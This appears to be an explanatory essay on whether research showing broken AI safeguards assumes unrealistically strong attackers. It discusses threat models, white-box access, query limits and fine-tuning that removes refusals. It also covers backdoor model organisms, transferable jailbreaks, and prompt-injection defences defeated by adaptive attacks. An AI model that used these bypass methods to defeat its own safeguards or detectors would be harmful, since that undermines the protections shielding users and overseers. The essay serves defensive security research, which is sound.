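# Whether demonstrations of broken AI safeguards assume unrealistically strong attackers

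## What counts as breaking a safeguard, and what an attacker is assumed to have

AI developers build safeguards into their systems, which are measures meant to stop a system from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Researchers regularly publish demonstrations of safeguards failing and conclude that the developer had false assurance, meaning confidence based on tests too weak to reveal the failure. Critics reply that the attacker in these demonstrations often has a copy of the model, can retrain it, planted the flaw being exploited, or has unlimited attempts, and that few real attackers have any of these advantages.

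Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people use the same few terms, especially "white-box", for quite different attackers.

### Where safeguards sit

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, which determine how the model responds to any input. Most users never have this file, and instead send text to a company that runs the model on its own servers and can add other software around it. A safeguard can therefore be built into the weights or into the surrounding software.

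Refusal training changes a model's weights. After the model has learned from a very large body of text, the developer trains it further on example answers and human ratings until it declines harmful requests. The knowledge needed to answer them generally remains. Unlearning also changes the weights, but is meant to remove particular knowledge, so that the model can reveal less if it stops refusing. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make such changes last, so that later alterations to the weights either fail to undo the safeguard or require much more effort.

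Input and output classifiers are part of the service. They are separate programs, often smaller models, that screen requests before they reach the main model and answers before they reach the user. Account monitoring is even further removed from the model. The provider looks for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests and can restrict or ban the account. The distinction between weights and service is not absolute, because a provider can also monitor a model's internal activity while it runs, as *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models and defences against them, points out.

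A safeguard's location matters because anyone who copies the weights can run the model outside the service. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) proposes guards before and after the model to protect both commercial services and open models that attackers can run themselves. That seems too hopeful for open models, because an attacker running his own copy can leave the guards out. Conversely, stripping refusal training from a downloaded model does not test the classifiers and account checks that a customer of a hosted model would also have to get past.

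### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what he wants, and what access, knowledge and resources he has. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, divides it into goals, knowledge and capabilities. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, adds the stage at which the attacker acts. Here it helps to split capabilities into access and resources, because an attacker can have much of one and little of the other.

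An attacker's goal may be to disrupt a service, make it misbehave or extract private data. For systems that generate text or images, NIST adds misuse, where the attacker wants to get around restrictions on what the system will produce. Most of the argument over safeguards concerns misuse. The attacker's usual tool is a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained or filtered to withhold. A universal jailbreak works across most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it far more useful to an attacker than a trick that works once. Whether the help matters depends on uplift, which is how much the system increases a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it.

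An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, and can use them to compute its internal states and its gradients (how small changes to an input would change the output). In weight modification, or tampering, the attacker changes the weights through further training or direct editing to remove a safeguard. Open-weight models allow all of this because anyone may download their weights.

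*Knowledge.* The attacker may know exactly which safeguards are in place and how they work, or only that the system keeps refusing their requests. An adaptive attack is designed or adjusted to defeat the specific defence under test, so it depends on at least some of this knowledge.

An attacker's resources include money, skill, time and computing power. Against a hosted model, the most important may be the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker can send before cost, detection or a ban stops them.

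*Timing.* Most attacks come after a model is released. An attacker with access to the training data or training code can act earlier and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Researchers who study backdoors usually plant them themselves. A model deliberately given a flaw so that it can be studied is called a model organism.

Without these particulars, the word "broken" means little. Carlini and colleagues treat the threat model as part of the defence, arguing that a claim of security without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They also hold that an attack must stay within the threat model the defenders stated. An attack from outside it can be useful research, and may show that the defence has little practical value, but it does not refute the defenders' claim.

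Attack success rates, which most of these papers report, need the same care. The rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of target requests on which an attack succeeds, and the two can differ greatly. If an attack works on 1 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 500 independent attempts at the same request has about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, warns against comparing success rates across threat models or attacker goals, because those rates measure different risks.

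### Levels of access

Between one message in a chat window and a copy of the weights lie several intermediate positions, and real people occupy most of them.

| Access | What the attacker can do | Usual label | A plausible holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt through a chat window | Send one prompt and read one reply | Black-box | A casual user who gives up at the first refusal |
| Repeated attempts, by chat or by API (the interface through which software sends requests) | Reword prompts in the light of earlier replies, until the query budget runs out | Black-box | A paying customer, perhaps with several accounts |
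| Repeated attempts with scores | Also see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Black-box or grey-box, depending on the author | A software developer whose API returns them |
| Fine-tuning through the provider | Train the model further on his own data, while the weights stay on the provider's servers | Grey-box | A business adapting a hosted model |
| Supervised access to internals | Examine internal states and gradients through a controlled interface, with no copy to take away | Grey-box or white-box, depending on the depth | An outside evaluator under contract |
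| Full possession of the weights | Read, run and alter the model with no provider watching | White-box | Anyone, if the weights are open; otherwise an insider or a thief |

*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reserves the white-box attacker for open release, insider threat and leaks, which match the holders in the bottom row. It treats black-box access as the most realistic assumption for commercial applications.

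Outside evaluators do not fit the table well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies querying a version of the model that has had no harmlessness training, or switching off its classifiers, as black-box access. Ordinary customers can do neither. A harmful answer obtained that way is evidence of what the model can do, but poor evidence of what the deployed service would let through. Evaluators may also have less time than an attacker. They often get days rather than weeks with a model before release, whereas an attacker can keep working on a released model for as long as it stays in use.

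### Knowing the defence and holding the weights

In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about how it works except the key. The rule is practical because armies lose equipment, staff take bribes, and changing a key is far easier than inventing a new cipher.

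Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning. They think it unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access. A defender may still keep some information secret, but it should generally be easy to replace if it leaks and impossible for an attacker to extract by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for every input meet these conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because anyone who can predict the correct output can subtract it from what the system returns and recover the secret.

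A model's weights don't fit the role of either the cipher or the key well. Unlike a key, they cannot be cheaply replaced with an equivalent set if they leak. They are more like a key in being hard to extract. NIST cites work finding that exact extraction through queries is impossible and that building even a functional equivalent is computationally prohibitive, although it also describes partial techniques that recover some information. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore justifies assuming that the attacker has a description of the safeguard, but not, by itself, that he has the weights. Whether he has them depends on how the developer released the model and how well it guards the file.

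The dispute often conflates an attacker's knowledge with their access, and the literature's vocabulary encourages this. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) places both on a single scale, from full understanding and complete access to neither. Yet an attacker can easily have one without the other. A customer who has read a company's published account of its classifiers knows about them but doesn't have the model's weights, while someone who downloads an open model may be unaware that its developer tried to make it unlearn part of biology. Work on auditing separates knowledge and access more carefully. Charnock and colleagues list model access and model information as separate things that a company may grant, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has a separate category, "outside-the-box", for documentation, source code, training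 data and the like.

The term "white-box" also covers both attackers who can only read a model's weights and attackers who can change them. The white-box attacker in *SoK* sees every parameter but may not fine-tune the model, while the one in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* may alter any parameter. A safeguard could hold against one of these attackers and fail against the other, and both results would be labelled "white-box".

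Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, dismiss as useless any security that holds only against an attacker who does not know a defence exists, because any serious attacker would consider that one might be in place. One of the two image-classifier defences they examined claimed only this kind of security. With full access to it, they used existing techniques to reduce the defended classifier's accuracy to zero. They add that even in the black-box model, the attacker knows which defence is in use and lacks only its exact parameters. Objecting to attackers having the weights is therefore not a reason to reject adaptive attacks in general, since a person can design one around a known defence and deliver it through a chat window.

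### The paper that set the pattern

The best-known early demonstrations attacked image classifiers with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person would not notice, but which the classifier gets wrong. Formally, an altered image x′ counts if its distance from the original, D(x, x′), is no greater than a small bound ε and the classifier labels it incorrectly. The bound makes the threat model unusually precise. With ε = 0.031, a common setting, no pixel may change by more than about 3 per cent of its range. Attacks on language models have no comparably precise limit, because a user can type anything.

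In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to be secure against white-box attackers, though without mathematical proof. Standard attacks at the time followed the classifier's gradient towards an error. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient missing, random or otherwise useless, so the standard attacks failed even though adversarial images still existed.

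The attacks broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Accuracy under attack dropped to between 0 and 9 per cent for the six, and was 55 per cent for the seventh, Defense-GAN. The attackers had the architecture, the weights and the details of each defence, but not the random values it would draw when run, and each attack took between 100 and 10,000 steps of computation. The attackers stayed within the threat model that each paper had set, so the results count as breaks under the strict rule above. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both relied on training the classifier on adversarial examples, and the new attacks did not disprove their more modest claims. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar exercise for language models, in which twelve published defences were defeated.

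Athalye and colleagues used white-box access because the defences were claimed to withstand it. They set a lower minimum for threat models in general. They believe any compelling threat model should at least let the attacker know the model's architecture and training algorithm and send it queries, but they don't include access to the weights or training data in that minimum.

Researchers still have a reason to start from the white-box case, because a defence that survives an attacker with full knowledge should also survive one with less, as Carlini and colleagues note. A defence that fails this harder test may still hold against ordinary customers, and the critics' argument is strongest in such cases. But Athalye and Carlini reported that, in their experience, defences insecure against white-box attacks tended to be insecure against black-box ones too, though they were judging image classifiers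 in 2018.

Athalye and colleagues were stricter about resources. They saw no point in artificially limiting an attacker's computation, for instance to fewer than several thousand steps, and argued that a defence is no more robust if it takes ten seconds to beat instead of one. That seems right for an attacker working on his own copy of a model. But when the target is a hosted service, each step may be a query that the provider can count, charge for and investigate.

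## The case that the assumed attackers are too strong

In July 2022 academics and practitioners met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to discuss the security of machine learning. Researchers had published thousands of attacks, yet several participants from industry kept saying, "Real attackers guess." Some of those present, with colleagues at Meta, Norton and elsewhere, developed the remark into a position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022). They argue that security is a matter of economics. Anyone with enough resources can break anything, so a defence exists to raise the attacker's costs, and an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works.

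On this view, demonstrations seem to assume too strong an attacker when they allow white-box access, unlimited queries, weight modification or planted backdoors. These are separate objections, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### White-box access

Critics doubt that an attacker can compute the gradients of somebody else's model. They would instead assume an outsider who sees at most the system's decisions and relies on experience and guesswork. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this objection about network intrusion detection, the software that monitors an organisation's traffic for break-ins. It argues that real attackers have no access to a deployed detector's gradients and that the detector's makers never meant outsiders to query it.

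To see what attackers do instead, Apruzzese and colleagues studied a security company's phishing detector, which uses image classifiers on screenshots of web pages. In July 2022 the detector processed hundreds of thousands of pages and flagged 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through 4,600 of these before they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The phishers had used crude tricks, such as restyling the impersonated company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23), cropping the image (20) or leaving the name out (16). Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades, and the researchers found no sign that these phishers had used gradients.

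Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people working on AI in industry to find out how often outsiders have the access that research assumes. They asked who could reach the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs, and compared the answers with the requirements of the six most studied kinds of attack. In one of these, evasion, an attacker alters an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Only 4.1 per cent of respondents gave third parties both the model and the ability to feed it inputs, as white-box evasion requires. A larger share, 34.6 per cent, gave third parties the access that black-box evasion requires.

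These percentages count projects, so they are a limited measure of harm. An openly released model counts as one project no matter how many people download it. The survey also left out people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT, so its results describe ordinary industrial machine learning better than they describe the companies that build large language models.

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines one published attack to show what researchers miss when they assume white-box access. A hospital uses a model to flag staff who open patients' records without good reason. The attacker, a doctor or nurse, wants to look at a record unnoticed and makes other requests as cover. With white-box access to the detector and the full access log, the attack hid the target request 77 per cent of the time and the cover requests every time. With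 only part of the log, the rates fell to 70 per cent for the target request and 25 per cent for the cover requests.

Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get the IT department's detector and probe it unnoticed. Even the partial log covers nearly 25,000 requests a week, while they estimate that a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would observe about 140. The comparison is rough, since one patient can generate many requests, but the gap is very large. Only the IT staff plausibly have such access, and they could bypass the detector altogether. That would be an insider problem, which a more robust model would not fix.

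### Unlimited queries

Many black-box attacks work by trial and error, but critics dispute that a target would allow so many attempts, and they would limit the number an attacker gets. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook handles spam. The first layer of checks looks for automation, which stops rapid, repeated probing. The next checks how the account got permission to post, and another looks for behaviour unlike that of normal users. A post reaches the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack only after it passes these layers. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer caught him, and the same post may get a different response next time.

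Counting queries alone can mislead, however, so a realistic attacker's budget also has to include time and skill. In a 2021 contest, entrants had to disguise ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked to visitors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 320 had two specialists and took until the last of the contest's 42 days, partly because they were waiting to see how their rivals did. One person working alone finished in 12 days with 608 queries. The team that used 9,982 had automated its queries and probably spent little human effort.

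The practitioners Grosse and colleagues surveyed tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 37 per cent allowed none, roughly 16 per cent allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. In eight of the eleven black-box evasion papers used for comparison, the attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8 per cent of respondents reported. The mismatch Grosse and colleagues see between research and practice is smaller than it looks, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the operator permits more, and about 24 per cent of respondents did. They add that operators can easily impose a limit, so a security assessment should not depend on today's settings.

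Researchers at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them, make this complaint about attacks on chatbots. In *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025) say that realistic attacks on black-box models should assume limited queries, because the provider can patch the weakness or ban the user. They are criticizing attacks that make unrestricted queries "without disguising the attacker's intent". An attacker who does disguise his intent may be able to make many more queries before the provider stops him. Wang and colleagues don't measure how many queries a live service tolerates.

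The argument for limits depends on the kind of harm. If a small share of users makes most of the harmful requests, and each answer does a little damage, a provider can prevent most of the damage by finding and banning those users after the fact. Wang and colleagues accept that this approach fails where a single answer could be catastrophic.

### Weight modification

For a hosted service, the critics would replace the attacker who alters the weights with a customer who can write prompts and perhaps use any fine-tuning the provider sells. In a survey by Grosse and colleagues, three-quarters of respondents said third parties had no access to their model, and 7.7 per cent said it was public.

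When the model is public, though, it is more realistic to assume a stronger attacker. Wang and colleagues say that attacks on white-box models should assume fine-tuning. Anyone who can run a model and compute its gradients can generally also train it for a few steps, which is generally enough to break its safeguards. Someone who wants harmful help from a downloaded model therefore has little reason to spend hours searching for a clever prompt.

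Taken together, the two demands mean that the same published attacker can be too strong for one target and too weak for another.

| What the published attacker does | Against a hosted service | Against an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses gradients to find a jailbreak and leaves the weights alone | Too strong, because customers do not have the weights | Too weak, because he could fine-tune |
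| Sends thousands of openly harmful prompts | Too strong, because the provider can patch or ban | Too weak, because he could fine-tune instead |
| Fine-tunes the model until it stops refusing | Too strong, unless the provider sells fine-tuning with few checks | Realistic |

Wang and colleagues make one exception, for developers preparing a model for release behind an API, who may still find white-box tests useful for reaching a higher standard of robustness. They don't address at this point that attackers can prepare a jailbreak on a model they hold and then try it on one they don't. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, did this with jailbreaks built on open models and found that success rates stayed high on most of the major models they tried, including OpenAI's GPT models. The label "too strong"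 in the table's first row therefore applies only to an attacker who needs the target's own gradients.

The attackers assumed in published research can also be too weak. Much of that research looks for a single message that makes a model misbehave, but users hold conversations. Wang and colleagues want multi-turn attacks to take priority, because models trained to resist single-message jailbreaks remain highly vulnerable to attacks spread over several messages.

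### Planted backdoors

To use a backdoor planted through training data, an attacker must alter that data and later send the finished model an input containing the trigger. Critics question how often outsiders can do both. Among the practitioners surveyed by Grosse and colleagues, 6.6 per cent said that third parties could reach their training data, and 4.7 per cent said that third parties could both reach the data and submit inputs. Attackers in studies may also alter more data than real ones could. In 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, a range that Grosse and colleagues found to be rare in practice. They recommend that researchers study attackers who can alter less than 10 per cent.

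In the same survey, almost half of the respondents (48.1 per cent) fine-tuned a model they got from somebody else. An attacker could supply such a model with the backdoor already inside, without needing access to the victim's data. Only 12 of the 32 papers studied victims who fine-tune an outside model.

The objection is different for language models, because in some experiments the researchers plant the flaw themselves. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), for example, planted a backdoor to test whether safety training would remove it. A critic would prefer evidence from flaws that arise in ordinary training or that an outsider has managed to insert.

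### Putting jailbreaks on the same budget

Boreiko and colleagues tried to design a test that is realistic in some of the ways critics want. They wanted to compare jailbreaks on equal terms, since some attacks produce gibberish and others fluent prose, and the computing power they need varies widely. Their attacker can send only one message to a model with a safety-focused system prompt (standing instructions from the provider). They count the arithmetic operations used to prepare the attack and reject any prompt that looks too little like real text.

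The measure of unnatural text is perplexity, which is high when words follow one another in unexpected ways. Boreiko and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens (words or pieces of words) in a collection of a trillion tokens. The probability P(b | a) is the number of times b follows a, divided by the number of times a appears, with a small correction for pairs that never occur. For a window of eight tokens w₁ to w₈, the perplexity is

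(1/P(w₂ | w₁) × 1/P(w₃ | w₂) × … × 1/P(w₈ | w₇))^(1/7).

If each token had a 1 in 100 chance of following the last, the perplexity would be 100. The filter rejects a prompt if any window of tokens reaches a perplexity of 38,276, a threshold high enough that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text passes.

Boreiko and colleagues ran five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests. Without the filter, the most successful attacks were PRS and GCG, the two that tend to produce gibberish. The filter cut their success to almost nothing and barely affected the fluent attacks, so stopping there would have put the fluent attacks ahead. When the researchers adapted every attack to the filter, the original ranking returned.

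| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Requests that succeeded, no filter | Requests that succeeded, attack adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | Random search | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | Search guided by gradients | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Fluent text, with help from another model | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by another model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Search among likely continuations | 10% | 10% |

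The filter lowered success rates for the strongest attacks, which supports the critics' view that realistic constraints matter. But the attacks that people often dismiss as impractical still outperformed the others once they were adapted. The most successful attack didn't need white-box access. GCG, the only one of the five that did, came a distant second.

An earlier workshop version shows how easily a test meant to be realistic can make models look safer than they are. *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* reported that even the best adapted attacks struggled to exceed a 40 per cent success rate against safety-trained models, and concluded that current models were less prone to attack than people had believed. In the later paper, the adapted random search succeeded on 45 to 96 per cent of requests, depending on the model. Boreiko and colleagues say their first adaptations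 were weaker and that they improved them after talking to the attack's inventors. That probably explains much of the difference, though the two versions may also have tested different models.

The budget counts computation but not queries, which the critics care about. An attack could use little computation and still send a hosted service enough odd-looking prompts to get the account banned.

### What the critics fear will be lost

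Computer security researchers have long valued defences that make attacks harder without making them impossible. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) applies to AI the principle of work factor, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, a good defence takes few resources from the defender and forces the attacker to use disproportionately more. Apruzzese and colleagues also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

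Eykholt and colleagues think that academic standards discourage useful defences of this sort. Athalye and colleagues had concluded that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. According to Eykholt and colleagues, reviewers now expect a defence to be almost perfect on an isolated model, reject papers on the mere suspicion that somebody will break the defence later, and are more lenient with attack papers. All 31 defences against evasion in a widely used IBM toolbox work on the model itself, by filtering out hostile inputs or improving its performance on them. Yet the attacks need a stage of probing that looks unlike normal use, and Eykholt and colleagues report that simple detection at that stage can stop existing attacks before they start. They complain that defenders cannot take credit for this because the custom is to assume an adaptive attacker.

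Whether a partial defence is worth having depends on how much of a burden it adds, and for whom. Boreiko and colleagues also tested filters that use the target model's own perplexity instead of word-pair counts. Against one Llama 2 model, the adapted random search succeeded on 62 per cent of requests with either kind of filter, but it needed about 4.5 times as much computation with the model-based one. On a processor doing 10¹⁴ operations a second, that is roughly 39 minutes instead of 9. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of robustness, and the extra half hour seems unlikely to deter anyone with their own hardware. Partial defences can also burden honest users. The word-pair filter rejected 29 per cent of the test requests when they were translated into German, and 69 per cent when they were translated into Finnish.

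Critics also worry that researchers spend their effort on attacks that nobody mounts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Nearly three-quarters of the 88 focused on attacks. Image data featured in 63 per cent, and malware, phishing or intrusion detection in only 5 per cent. A fifth experimented on real systems, and three gave any cost in dollars. The review shows that the field is skewed, but not that the neglected defences would have worked.

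### From "not seen" to "not a threat"

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that the slogan "real attackers don't compute gradients" goes further than the evidence for it. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They also say that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a phishing page without asking the attacker. On their conference poster, they concede that "Maybe real attackers do compute gradients".

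An absence of sightings is informative only if someone would probably have noticed the attack. If reviewers had a one per cent chance of recognising each gradient-based attack, they would miss all of fifty such attacks about 60 per cent of the time (0.99^50). The phishing study sampled only pages about which the detector was uncertain, so it would have excluded any fully successful attack, which the detector would have rated as harmless with high confidence. Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners how detectable attacks would be, but the answers were too scattered around the middle of the scale to be useful. The researchers also warn that their survey covers only the routes practitioners know about, and that the real threat may be higher.

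Even if the record is complete, phishers' present habits partly reflect how weak the present safeguards are. Phishers blur logos because that still works, and if detectors improved, some would presumably try something harder. The head of AI at the security firm Sophos, whom Apruzzese and colleagues quote in support of their case, said that the expensive part of such an attack is building a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious watermarks, not the optimisation itself. That explains why criminals haven't bothered, but it also suggests that the mathematics would not hold them back for long.

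Attackers without gradients may also be able to exploit weaknesses that were found with them. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best, without using gradients. The random search that worked so well for Boreiko and colleagues is an attack of this kind.

Some writers nevertheless treat the missing evidence as a reason to defend less. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) accurately reports the finding as a failure to identify any attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense* uses it to argue that most defences against gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits. That may be right for intrusion detection, whatever the incident reports contain, mainly because outsiders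 can neither obtain nor query the model. The same reasoning does not apply to a chatbot that anyone can query, and still less to a model that anyone can download.

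## The case for testing against the strongest attacker

Few of the people who publish these demonstrations claim that a phisher or a curious customer will compute gradients. Critics tend to treat the assumed attacker as a description of a real one, which makes it a problem that nobody has seen him. Most defenders of the demonstrations use him to find out how badly a safeguard could fail, because that limits what weaker attackers, or cleverer ones who come later, might achieve. The attacker needn't exist for this purpose, so long as we can learn something from his success about attackers who do.

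Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compare testing against the strongest attacker to designing buildings to bear several times the expected load. They tamper with models for two purposes, which they keep separate. If a model is open, might leak, or has a provider that sells fine-tuning, a real attacker could tamper with it. If attackers can only send it prompts through an API, tampering helps estimate what prompts that nobody has thought of yet might achieve. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, draw a similar line between studying real vulnerabilities and advancing scientific understanding. They want researchers to state in every paper which of these they are doing, and reviewers to judge the paper accordingly.

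### What a weak test leaves out

Testers want to know how much damage the worst possible input could do. They can't try every input, so they run an attack and record the most damage it causes. The worst possible input would do at least that much damage, and maybe far more.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put this formally for image classifiers. Let ℓ be the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, and let N(x) be all the altered versions of an image x that the threat model allows. The true risk is

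L = E[ the largest ℓ(x′) for any x′ in N(x) ],

where E is the average over images. A tester who uses a particular attack f measures something else:

L̂(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x)) ].

The attack returns only one of the allowed images, so L̂(f) cannot be larger than L. Uesato and colleagues call the difference, L − L̂(f), the model's obscurity to that attack. Testing on more images reduces ordinary sampling error but not obscurity, because it doesn't improve the attack.

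To measure the difference, they attacked five published defences with a method that estimates gradients from the model's outputs, so that obfuscating gradients would not be enough to protect a defence. Two defences had kept 75 per cent accuracy in the kind of test their designers used, but one fell to zero and the other to below 10 per cent. Two more fell from 36 per cent to below 1 per cent and from 15 per cent to zero. Only a classifier trained on adversarial examples more or less kept its score, at 47 per cent.

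One of the defences that fell from 75 per cent to zero was a denoiser, which cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. Yet Uesato and colleagues also list it as real progress against outsiders who have no access to the model and don't know which defence is in place. The 75 per cent is arguably the figure that matters for such outsiders, but nobody can tell from that figure alone whether harmful images are rare or the test was bad at finding them. If the test was bad, the protection lasts only until somebody uses a better attack.

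As with limits on queries, how much this matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. Uesato and colleagues have in mind systems for which a single catastrophic error is unacceptable.

### Twelve defences and a determined attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, applied this argument to language models in October 2025. They complained that designers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks, or on a generic automated attack with a small computing budget. Some of the twelve defences they chose were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others were meant to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that an AI system reads for its user, such as an email.

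The defences covered most of the common approaches. Three gave the model extra or rearranged instructions, and three trained it on examples of attacks. Four were separate detectors that screened the model's inputs or outputs. The last two depended on keeping a secret from the attacker.

Nasr and colleagues considered three levels of access: the full weights, outputs with the model's probabilities, and outputs alone. For each defence, they chose whichever of four kinds of attack they thought most likely to beat it. One used gradients, one trained another language model to write attacks by rewarding it for success, one evolved a pool of candidate texts, and one was a contest in which people wrote the attacks. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

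Only one of the twelve defences was tested with the gradient attack, and the trained attacker, which doesn't use gradients, did slightly better against it (succeeding on 98 per cent of requests, compared with 96). Objections to white-box access therefore have little force against this paper, but objections to the attacker's resources are stronger. The trained attacker started from a private model that had no safety training, and the evolving attack had access to the detectors' confidence scores. Someone who plants text in a stranger's inbox would not normally see those scores, or even the assistant's reply, though they might practise on their own account with the same product.

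They openly ignore the attacker's costs. Their aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense" but to find out whether it is effective. They accept that a defence can rest on computational difficulty, as ciphers do, provided that breaking it would take more computation than present technology can deliver. A defence that falls to a cluster of processors running for 24 hours does not qualify. Apruzzese and colleagues, by contrast, hold that the purpose of a defence is to raise the attacker's costs. A defence that takes a day on a cluster to break might be more than enough to send a phisher elsewhere, but it would be a poor safeguard against somebody seeking a weapon.

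Even so, the paper contains some evidence about difficulty. Seven of the defences faced the same evolving attack on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, with a limit of 800 queries per case. These are the results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model in 2025:

| Defence | Cases where a stock attack succeeded | Cases where the evolving attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
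|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks out trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

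The rows for MELON and PIGuard show false assurance most clearly, because anyone who ran only the stock attack would have seen no failures. The query counts leave out cases where the attack never succeeded, so they make the defences look weaker than they were. Even so, they are tiny compared with the count for GCG, the gradient search described earlier, which normally makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or about 256,000.

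Results were less one-sided on GPT-5 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The evolving attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases with no defence, and in 47 to 81 per cent with one. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would have raised these figures, which is plausible but untested. They also left out agents that fix their plan of action before reading any outside text, because the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen cases. Nasr and colleagues say such designs suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what an agent can do, but the designs do show that not every defence must fail against a strong attacker.

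The human contest is relevant to the remark from Dagstuhl that real attackers guess. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent work, but they didn't know whether any defence was running. People and the evolving attack both tried 29 of the set-ups. At least one person succeeded in each of these, while the evolving attack succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favours the humans, since many people attempted each set-up and the evolving attack had only one run. Among the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the evolving attack. Still, guessing with feedback was enough to beat defences whose designers had reported almost no failures.

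Success rates per submission give a different impression. With one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of human submissions that worked from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. That would be a large improvement for a provider that bans people after a few suspicious attempts. But that share rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent when PromptGuard protected another version. PromptGuard is a detector and can hardly have helped the attackers, so these rates probably depend a good deal on who was trying and how much practice they had.

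Nasr and colleagues concede that detectors are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, so they can be a useful but limited part of a larger defence. This is close to the credit that Eykholt and colleagues wanted defenders to get. The two groups still disagree about whether a designer may call such a defence robust.

### What it is worth to know the defence

MELON provides a rare measurement of how much an attacker gains from knowledge alone. It runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent tries to take the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON flags the action as the result of planted text. The check works best if the attacker doesn't know the replacement request.

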